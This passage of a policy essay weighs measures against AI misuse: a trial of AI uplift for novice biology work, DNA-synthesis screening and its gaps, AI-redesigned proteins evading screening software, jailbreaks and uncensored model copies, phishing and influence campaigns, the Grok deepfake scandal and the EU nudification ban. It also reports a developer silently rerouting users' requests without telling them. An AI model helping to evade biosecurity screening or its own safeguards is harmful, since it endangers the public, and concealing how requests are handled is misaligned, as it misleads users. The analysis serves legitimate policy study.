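They therefore pooled all five tasks in a further analysis, which they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI probably helped somewhat, but it may have made no difference, and it probably didn't triple the chance of success. The AI group also got further through the work, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

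In the simple model of harm, suppose the number of attempts is the same with or without AI, and every attacker has AI, which multiplies the chance of success by *u*. A perfect ban then prevents a share 1 − 1/*u* of the harm, which is about 30% if *u* is 1.42 and about 62% if it is 2.62. A structural measure that halved everyone's chance of success would prevent 50%, so the ban would do better only if *u* were above 2. The trial's interval includes 2, so it doesn't settle which measure is better, although at its central estimate the structural measure would prevent more harm. The calculation also assumes that success on a laboratory task predicts success in an attack.

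### Why the result may not last

The work in the trial was in some ways easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But the trial may have understated what AI can do, because participants had only four hours of training in using the models, they couldn't study outside the sessions, and the models are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

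How much a better model would help depends on why the novices failed. One explanation is that laboratory work needs manual skill that people can't easily learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But the models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to an analysis of the participants' transcripts by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A model that makes fewer mistakes would remove part of the difficulty, even if its users had no more manual skill.

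Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein by about 40%. People still had to keep the laboratory running, so the system is not yet close to doing the work for a novice. If such laboratories become common, their operators will be able to check customers as DNA suppliers do.

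Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. A February 2026 paper, described in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, studied how much AI helps novices with biology tasks on a computer. Such a study can show whether a model improves people's answers, but not whether they can do the physical work.

The trial also provides little evidence about people with some scientific training, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest these skills may explain why other researchers have seen AI speed up the work of trained scientists. The biological cases in Anthropic's threat report, discussed earlier, also involved trained scientists. A policy based only on results from novices could therefore miss the people AI helps most.

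### What the developers say

AI companies sound more worried about their newest models than the trial would suggest. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic now wants to reserve its models' most advanced biological abilities for trusted users.

Developers must make these judgements before release, based on what a model might do for the most capable user who gets past its safeguards. Hong and colleagues measured what typical beginners achieved, so the developers and the trial can both be right. The developers' conclusions also rely heavily on their own unpublished tests, so outsiders can't easily check them. One exception is SecureBio's review of the full chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, listed in another edition of Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. SecureBio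 called it the first outside review of its kind.

The heads of the leading AI companies have also asked for controls outside AI. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 that called on the United States to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. This would place little burden on the AI companies, since the suppliers would do the screening, but their support suggests that they don't expect safeguards on models to be enough.

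### Restricting a tool that can design poisons

Anderljung and Hazell think a restriction on an AI capability is easiest to justify when measures at later stages work poorly, the possible harm is large and the restriction hardly affects legitimate users. They apply this reasoning to the drug-discovery model described earlier, which two researchers used to design poisons. That case meets the first two conditions, so the argument for a restriction depends on how much it would hinder legitimate users.

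Restricting this tool would have little effect on legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell propose a toxicity filter with exceptions for approved researchers. Drug developers normally set such a model to avoid toxic molecules, so the filter would mostly withhold results they would have thrown away. The company running the service could also record what each customer generated, which might let the police intervene before an attack.

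A general-purpose model is a harder case because a vaccine developer and an attacker may want the same explanation of how a virus behaves. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), says that a model that can help with legitimate virology could probably help with harmful experiments too. He concludes a developer cannot minimise the risk and maximise usefulness at the same time.

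Restricting specialised tools has a different weakness, which is that people can build the tools themselves, as the toxin researchers did. Hindustan Times notes that in biology a relatively small model trained on the right data can do advanced design work. Controls on large data centres would hardly affect such a model. This is probably why Anderljung and Hazell expect controls outside AI to matter even more than limits on the tool. They suggest that companies that make chemicals to order should screen the orders and cooperate with the police. The Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts many of the ingredients, but new poisons may not be on any list, so they think these controls may need updating as AI produces more of them.

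### How DNA screening works

Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer sends. The company first compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, their institution and the purpose of the order, then fills, delays or refuses the order. Customers with ordinary requests may not notice the screening, but a virologist with a good reason to order a dangerous sequence may have to explain why they need it.

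Several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Membership is voluntary, and Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* calls for binding rules. Gammack works for a synthesis company, so he has an interest in making rivals bear the same costs, but his reasoning is sound. Screening is expensive and delays some orders, so a supplier that skips it may win business from one that doesn't.

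On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy for research that the US government funds. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must:

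- screen all but the shortest orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- check who its customers are
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

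The policy takes effect in stages and won't be fully in force until October 2027. It doesn't apply to companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. Many suppliers serve customers with and without federal funding and may decide to screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require this. A Senate bill, described in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, would have the Commerce Department require every gene-synthesis provider to screen orders and customers. A similar bill is before the House.

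### Gaps in the screening

A careful attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't screen. According to ChinaTalk, about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, so an American rule would leave many suppliers uncovered. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks the American market could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers that want to sell to American laboratories would have to meet American standards. Suppliers that sell only in their home countries would not have this incentive.

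Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that helped pay for the Hong trial, has proposed targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

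To see why this uncertainty matters, suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders and that 90% of those would catch a particular dangerous one. Then 72% of suppliers would stop it. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28% chance of success, and a refusal may lead to a visit from the police. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen faces no such risk. Keeping the gaps secret can therefore protect as much as a large improvement in the screening software, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check that suppliers keep their promises.

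Several American scientists have welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but pointed out its limits. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who thinks the policy will make misuse harder but finds some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it doesn't cover every way of making a dangerous pathogen or every machine already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparations, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

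Other physical controls also have gaps. American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. The US government has also tried to reduce dangerous research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that since July 2026 the government has refused to fund work likely to make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways, if the consequences for society could be serious. Like the screening policy, this one works mainly through federal grants.

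### Sequences designed by AI

Screening that looks for similarity to known threats works less well if AI can produce something that looks different but does the same thing. In October 2025, researchers reported in Science that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could evade the screening software that suppliers use. They ran the tests on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. Hindustan Times reports that the screening companies distributed fixes before the paper appeared.

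This resembles how software flaws are fixed, with defenders told first. It went well because the researchers reported the weakness and the companies acted quickly. Someone who finds the next weakness may keep it secret, and a supplier that never installs the fix remains exposed. AI design has also advanced since then. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed complete genomes for 16 working viruses, all of which infect only bacteria.

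Regulators have been trying to define danger by what a sequence does. An earlier US framework was due to start doing so on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that deadline, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out that the government hadn't published the guidance suppliers needed. The November policy then replaced that framework and made NIST responsible for maintaining the list of dangerous sequences and testing the screening software. Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is scientifically difficult, so better rules will help only as fast as the software improves.

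### Filtering the model or vetting the biologist

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of a model's training data. Casper recommends removing much of the research related to biological hazards. A jailbreak that gets past a model's refusals still can't extract knowledge the model never acquired, and some of this protection remains after the weights are published.

Filtering also deprives vaccine researchers of a model with this knowledge. A user might restore some of it by giving the model scientific papers, but that takes effort and some understanding of what is missing, so filtering probably hinders novices more than experts.

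Vetted access lets approved biologists keep using the full model, as in Greenblatt's proposal for a separate biology service. Governments are starting to support this approach. Hindustan Times reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to work with the lab and to consider providing trusted access to its leading Gemini models and its specialised science models.

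| Measure | If the attacker changes model | If the attacker is a trained scientist | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Still works | May pass the customer check | Delays to some orders |
| Filtered training data | Fails if the other model is unfiltered | Helps little, since they know much of the material | A weaker model for some research |
| Vetted access | Fails if the other model is open to all | May be approved | Applications and monitoring |

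None of the three is reliable against a scientist at a respected institution, who may be able to order materials and get approval to use a model as part of ordinary work. Against a novice, they can reinforce one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that restrictions on models keep good advice from half of all novices, and that screening stops 70% of the attacks that novices with good advice would otherwise complete. Together they would prevent 85% of those attacks. If a capable open-weight model made the restrictions useless, screening would still prevent 70%, whereas the restrictions would prevent only 50% if screening failed. With different figures, the restrictions could prevent more attacks than screening, but only screening would still work once such a model was public.

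### Looking back from an attack that hasn't happened

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has occurred and work out what choices led to it. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, written for Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) apply this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They look for mistakes by AI developers, companies that distribute models, and governments, and finish with nine falsifiable predictions. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

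Casper expects the model behind such an attack to be either open-weight or a closed one with poor safeguards. Developers of closed models can combine filtered training data, training to refuse, checks on requests and answers, and monitoring of individual users. He thinks a company that does all of this well can make its model very, though not perfectly, secure against sustained misuse. AISI got single harmful answers from Fable 5 within hours, which is a reason for caution, but single answers are less useful to an attacker than weeks of help.

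Distributors have to decide whether to host models that users have altered so they no longer refuse harmful requests. Casper says Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 such models. He describes governments' task as making catastrophes less frequent and easier to endure, which requires both restrictions and resilience.

He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks than about cyberattacks, because there is less open research and no major incident to study. He mentions an attack in India and says the people involved had consulted AI models about making a toxic substance. This shows interest in using AI this way, but it doesn't show that the models gave them anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

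If Casper is right about the kind of model, the first major attack would strengthen the case against publishing the weights of models with advanced biological skills. An attack using a closed model with strong safeguards would instead count against relying on access control. To learn whether guarding the physical steps works better, investigators would also have to trace the materials. If the attackers had bought them from a supplier that didn't screen, wider screening might have prevented the attack whatever model they used. If every supplier had followed the rules and the attack had still succeeded, the case for keeping biologically capable models private would be much stronger.

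## Fraud, influence campaigns and intimate images: misuse that needs no frontier model

Restricting access to models can limit the spread of biological knowledge because few models have it. Writing a convincing email, filling a website with fake opinions or making a fake nude from someone's photograph takes far less ability, and tools for all three have existed for years. Withholding the newest model therefore barely changes who can do these things. A better model could make each attempt more likely to succeed, for instance by keeping up a long conversation with a victim, but most of the harm would continue without it.

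None of these harms compares with a pandemic, but they are common, and a single case can ruin the victim's savings or reputation.

### What stops a phishing email

A model can't detect the purpose of a phishing email it is asked to draft, and if it refuses, a criminal can use another model. Anderljung and Hazell add that a motivated attacker could retrain a model to write such messages.

A mail filter can use evidence that the model lacks, such as who sent a message and what is attached. A blacklist of malicious web addresses can stop the recipient from opening a harmful link. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call scanners and blacklists the best defences against phishing.

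Rao and Reiley, researchers at Microsoft and Google, made a rough estimate in 2012, cited by Anderljung and Hazell, that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in blocking it. That would mean the defences keep out about 99.7% of spam. But much spam is crude advertising sent in bulk, so filters probably stop a smaller share of messages tailored to one person. The estimate is also much older than today's language models.

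When a defence already stops nearly everything, small changes in its accuracy matter a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals send a million phishing emails, filters stop 99% of them, and 1% of the people who receive the remaining 10,000 lose $1,000 each, for a total of $100,000. The loss doubles if better writing gets 2% of the emails through, and halves if a better filter lets through only 0.5%. If a model refused to write the emails and nine in ten criminals switched to another model, the loss would fall by only 10%.

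A bank can still act after the email has deceived the victim. If it holds the first payment to a new recipient for a day, the victim has time to realise what happened, and the bank can check whether other customers have complained about the same recipient. In the example, a delay that let half the victims cancel would save $50,000. The delay would work just as well against a fraudulent phone call. But it holds up honest payments, some urgent, and does nothing for a victim who has given away a password to confidential files.

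Reimbursement rules decide who bears the loss. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 after card fraud, and some online marketplaces refund misled customers even where no law requires it. Refunds reduce fraud only if the company that pays them improves its checks in response, and they could make some customers less careful. The American rule covers only unauthorised card use, so it doesn't protect someone whom a scammer persuades to send a bank transfer.

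Delays and reimbursement work better together. Customers dislike delays, so a bank has little reason to impose them unless it must refund its customers' losses.

### Influence campaigns and the accounts they need

In 2019 a Harvard student submitted 1,001 comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme, written with GPT-2, a model far weaker than current chatbots. Anderljung and Hazell report that officials took the comments seriously until the student told them where they came from. Partly in response, the US government's portal for comments on federal rules added security measures such as CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs. Restricting the best models of 2026 would not stop a campaign like this. Checks on the portal can help, although CAPTCHAs are probably a weaker barrier now that AI systems can operate a web browser.

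The number of messages is a poor guide to a campaign's effect. The Idaho comments went to officials whose job was to read them, whereas 1,001 posts from new social media accounts might reach almost nobody. To judge a measure, researchers would need to know how many real people saw the posts and whether any changed their minds. Social media platforms can at least count views, but an AI developer usually sees only the text.

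Because of this difference, a propaganda campaign loses more when a platform closes its fake accounts than when an AI company bans the people running it. Closing the fake accounts takes away the campaign's audience, which switching to another model won't restore. A ban from an AI company takes away one source of text, and the evidence on banned users suggests that many will find another.

The propagandist can open new accounts. Anderljung and Hazell discuss making this harder by checking users' identity documents or charging a small subscription fee. A network of 10,000 free accounts costs little to replace, but at $5 per account the operator would have to spend $50,000 every time the platform found the network. That would deter a hobbyist but is unlikely to deter a government. Honest users would have to pay too, and identity checks could endanger dissidents who post anonymously.

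Platforms can also limit how far posts spread without deciding who wrote them. In 2018 Facebook changed its algorithm to demote posts that came close to breaking its rules. A platform can also ask people to open an article before they share it. These measures slow both human and automated propaganda, but a rule that demotes divisive posts will also demote sincere political arguments.

Provenance labels depend more on cooperation. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* describes EU duties that began on 2 August 2026. AI providers must add marks that software can detect, and organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And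 Marking Deadline* (2026).

A propagandist will ignore the duty to disclose AI use, and can often remove a mark from text by having a second model paraphrase it. Marks are therefore most useful against careless operators who use mainstream products. They also show only that AI made something, so an honest campaign's illustrated leaflet gets the same label as a fake. Their main advantage is that they barely restrict legitimate users, which is why Anderljung and Hazell favour measures of this kind. The platform's control over accounts and reach is likely to matter more against an organised campaign.

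### Grok's image editor in January 2026

Restricting a product can work better for intimate images, even though the technology is old. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) says AI tools that undress people in photographs began spreading in 2017, and that people have downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made non-consensual intimate images much easier to produce. It was built into the social network X, so a user could find a photograph, alter it and publish the result in one place. Nolan (2026) reports that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent, including some of children.

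On Friday 9 January, Grok announced on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Deccan Herald's *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualised images* (2026) dates xAI's statement to Thursday, perhaps because of time zones. Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia followed on Sunday. They were the first countries to do so, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026).

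| Response | When | Who could still make the images with Grok | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit to paying users | 9 January | Subscribers, and reportedly some others | Free image tools |
| National block | 10 and 11 January | People outside Indonesia and Malaysia | All of Grok, including text |
| Removal of the function for everyone | Not part of the 9 January change | Nobody, if the removal works | Depends on how much xAI removes |

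Limiting image generation to paying users was a weak form of access control. Dawn's *Grok to offer image generation only to paid subscribers after backlash* notes that subscribers must supply card and personal details, which could help the police trace an offender. But payment details give no information about the person in the photograph, and an abuser with a subscription could carry on. Capacity's *Grok turns off AI image generator for most users* (2026) also relays reports that people without a subscription could still edit images.

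Malaysia and Indonesia found the existing controls on Grok inadequate and blocked it, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). The blocks were a form of containment. They cut off harmless uses, such as answering questions, but did not stop a user in another country from using Grok to undress an Indonesian woman in a photograph and posting the result on X. The blocks were probably most useful as a way to put pressure on xAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Malaysia meant to keep its block until xAI had proper safeguards.

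Removing the function for everyone would protect people wherever the abuser lived. xAI could switch off all image editing, which would also prevent harmless edits such as brightening a holiday photograph, or it could make Grok refuse to sexualise pictures of real people. The second option needs a filter, and image filters block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a filter that blocks a swimmer's "breast stroke" but allows a violent picture if the user describes blood as red liquid. A filter that also checks the finished picture is therefore likely to do better than one that checks only the user's words.

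Some abusers would move to a dedicated app or run a model at home. But many people who typed a request into X might never have installed special software, so they are probably less likely than professional criminals to switch to another tool. Removing the technology from a popular product is enough to prevent that casual abuse, even if it remains available elsewhere.

### The European ban

The EU went beyond Grok and banned such tools. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, and the Council and Parliament added it during the negotiations in 2026. The ban became law in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, and has applied since 2 December 2026.

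The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as well as those that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A company may not put such a system on the market in two cases:

- Making this material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

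Nudification apps fall under the first case and general image editors under the second. The law therefore combines containment of the single-purpose product with a form of access control for the general one. Suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The William Fry briefing suggests that a company would struggle to comply just by forbidding misuse in its terms of service. The ban applies to people and organisations that use AI systems only if they set out to make the prohibited material.

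A tool meant for making intimate images can still be legal if the people in them consent. Under the recitals, which explain the law's aims, the tool's supplier should provide a reliable way to collect and prove that consent. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model cannot determine who has agreed, because the supplier has to find out by other means before the model makes the image.

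National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the first day, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). Such requests don't imply that a company has broken the law. They are a sensible place to start because an app's maker may be anonymous and based abroad, while many customers find the app through an app store or a search engine.

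It is too early to measure the ban's effect. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects it to make such images harder to create and to force large companies to think more about safeguards. Platforms hosted outside the EU will be harder to control.

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, warns that a broad ban could lead companies to filter too much, which would harm sex workers, sexual health information and lawful adult content. This is a real danger, since companies risk a large fine under the ban for filtering too little but none for filtering too much. The groups also argue that a company shouldn't be liable merely because somebody can jailbreak its general-purpose system. The law partly addresses this by requiring only reasonable safeguards, though companies are still expected to anticipate foreseeable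 jailbreaks and correct reported ones.

EDRi also points out that European companies may still export AI systems that they cannot sell at home. For intimate images, this could undermine protection within Europe too, because someone abroad can use an exported tool on a photograph of a European.

The United Kingdom has taken a similar approach through criminal law. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) guides the police on new offences that cover nudification tools. Making an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime, so the new offences extend liability to the people who make the tools.

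### Taking images down

People will still make some images with private copies of models, which rules about products cannot reach. The remaining defence is to stop the images from spreading. According to LexisNexis, India announced during the Grok scandal that X had removed thousands of posts. Platforms can also compute a digital fingerprint of an image they have removed and use it to block further copies, as they already do with known images of child sexual abuse.

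Fingerprinting can't catch a new image, though, and classmates or colleagues may have seen it by the time a victim reports it. When the ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". Removal is still necessary because it works regardless of which tool made the image.

### When banning a function is the better measure

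Some functions have so little legitimate use that selective controls seem pointless. Kerry Smith, who heads the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child abuse images, said nudification apps have "no reason to exist as a product", according to Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'*. Anderljung and Hazell cite DeepNude, an early nudification app, as an example of a capability that society should prefer not to exist. They think tools for removing watermarks from AI-generated images probably also do more harm than good.

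Invented figures show why the argument works for an app but not for a general image editor. Suppose each produces 9,000 abusive images and each image does 100 units of harm, so each tool does 900,000 units of harm in total. The app also makes 1,000 harmless images, each worth 1 unit of benefit, while the editor makes 10 million of them.

| All figures invented | Harm prevented | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
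| Ban the app | 900,000 | 1,000 |
| Ban the editor | 900,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Make the editor refuse realistic nudity | 810,000 | 100,000 |

In the last row, we assume that the refusal stops 90% of the abuse and 1% of the harmless edits. The app and the editor do equal harm, but only the app is clearly worth banning. Removing one function from the editor preserves nearly all of its value.

The figures also depend on the assumption that nobody switches tools. If the law banned only the app, people could move to an editor with no safeguards, and the ban would achieve little. This is the strongest reason for the EU to regulate both kinds of tool.

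Banning single-purpose tools would fail against phishing, because criminals could use an ordinary chatbot instead of a program sold for writing fraudulent emails. Such a ban works best when general tools can refuse the same request without blocking much legitimate use, as they can with realistic nude images of real people. Fraudulent messages and propaganda look like ordinary writing, so mail providers, banks and social media platforms have a better chance of stopping the harm than the company that made the model.

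## Who bears the cost and who decides

A bank that delays a suspicious payment spends money to stop a crime that someone else's model may have made easier. People who agree on how well each measure works can still disagree about who should bear its cost and who should have the power to impose it.

### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary government intervention. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that officials expect but that hasn't occurred. It limits the freedom of people who aren't responsible for the harm. And it bypasses normal governance, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order. A measure with more of these marks needs a stronger justification, and a stronger one still if something less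 restrictive would deal with the same risk.

The order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had all three marks. Officials acted because of a jailbreak and fears about who might gain access, without public evidence that anyone had used either model to do harm. The burden fell on Anthropic and every customer for those models, including Americans whom the order did not cover. The government relied on existing export law, but applied it through a letter to one company, with no public debate beforehand.

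Pre-release review, in which the government tests a model before the developer releases it, is also precautionary and burdens developers who have done nothing wrong, but to a lesser degree. The version that President Trump ordered on 2 June is short and voluntary. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing when that order was still a rumour, put voluntary testing low on their scale and thought it might give defenders time to prepare.

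Structural measures can also raise concerns about who is affected and who decides. The White House's November policy on DNA screening is precautionary, burdens laboratories that have never misused anything, and did not go through Congress.

The second mark also depends on a disputed judgement about responsibility. Kapoor and Narayanan don't hold a developer responsible for what a criminal does with its model, yet later in the same essay they write that AI companies "create these risks". A company that sells a model able to write exploits may have made it easier for someone else to break into a hospital's computers. People who think this makes the company partly responsible will find a restriction on it much less extraordinary.

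### The executive order of 2 June

The review is part of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order mainly about computer security. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. This part of the order does not let the government require a licence or approval for a release.

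Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had a 90-day window and that the final order contains no criteria for choosing the partners. Early access lets a partner repair its systems before its competitors can, so officials could reward some companies and punish others by choosing who gets it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, which quotes him, adds that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued to overturn it.

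It is also unclear how voluntary the review is. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) suggests that companies with government contracts may have to take part. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export law to take two models off the market, which developers would have good reason to consider when deciding whether to cooperate.

The agencies finished designing the review by their deadline of 1 August. But the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether a company that declines the review loses anything.

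By December the administration had added several new bodies and agreements. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* describes Gold Eagle, a programme launched in July to coordinate the search for flaws in critical infrastructure and give private companies more access to advanced models. It also mentions the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence. The government's main civilian cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is not a member. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say CISA's absence could make it harder for the task force to work with the operators of essential services.

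Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also signed an accord with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so they mostly address loss of control and would do less to stop a customer from deliberately misusing a model.

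### Power and money

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects to the trend towards restricted access. The Washington think tank published it in June, while Fable 5 was offline. It argues that limited releases, export controls and strict safeguards let a few companies and agencies decide who may use advanced AI and how it answers them.

One of its examples is from the launch of Fable 5, when Anthropic did not notify users that it had diverted their requests about distillation to the weaker model, although it notified them of other diversions. Researchers accused Anthropic of misleading them and hampering open-source work, and on 11 June the company apologised and began notifying users of these diversions too. Users had no say in the original rule, and Anthropic changed it only because of public criticism.

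The Stimson Center also worries that governments will use safety controls to discipline companies, since the June restrictions followed a public dispute over the military's use of Claude. The order of 12 June showed other countries that Washington could cut off American models at will, which gives them a reason to choose Chinese ones.

These dangers are real. Publishing the weights of every model would prevent companies and officials from misusing a power to withhold access, but it would also prevent them from using that power to stop an attacker. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, so its disagreement with Toner, who wants limited delays, is fairly small.

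Its second argument is that restrictions take attention and money away from defence, and it cites the administration's proposal to cut CISA's budget by $700 million in 2027. The figure is real but probably misleading. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) traces a cut of $707 million to a budget summary and notes that another document implies a smaller one. SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump's fiscal 2027 budget* puts the smaller cut at $361 million and suggests that the two documents start from different baselines. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA's own detailed request would cut $386 million and 867 positions. According to AFCEA, an association for defence communications and electronics, the agency would have $2.49 billion left. A cut of $386 million would therefore be about 13% of the budget.

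It is also only a request. CPO Magazine reports that Congress reduced an earlier proposed cut from $491 million to $135 million. In early December 2026, lawmakers had not agreed on overall spending for 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

The loss of staff, by contrast, has already happened. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of CISA's workforce, have left or lost their jobs since January 2025. The administration made most of these cuts early in its term, more than a year before Anthropic withheld Mythos, so restrictions on AI can't have caused them. Restrictions also cost the government little, because the company loses the sales. The Stimson Center has shown that Washington was neglecting cyber defence while it tightened access, but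 not that one led to the other.

The order of 2 June gives more weight to defence than the Stimson Center acknowledges. Its "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, though the think tank describes it as a body for screening models. Other provisions aim to get better security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. However, the order provides no new money for these measures and makes them all subject to congressional appropriations.

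The administration has since begun rebuilding CISA. According to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*, the White House said in November that the agency had added more than 200 people, expected to hire over 400 more and was exempt from hiring limits. Even if all these hires add to current staff, they would replace only about 600 of the nearly 1,000 people who left.

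### Charging the victims

Supporters of restrictions can complain about cost too. If a developer releases a model that makes hacking easier, hospitals, banks and taxpayers have to pay for better defences against a danger they did nothing to create. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage of resilience that it imposes no costs on AI companies, but a hospital with a tight budget may see this as a subsidy for those companies.

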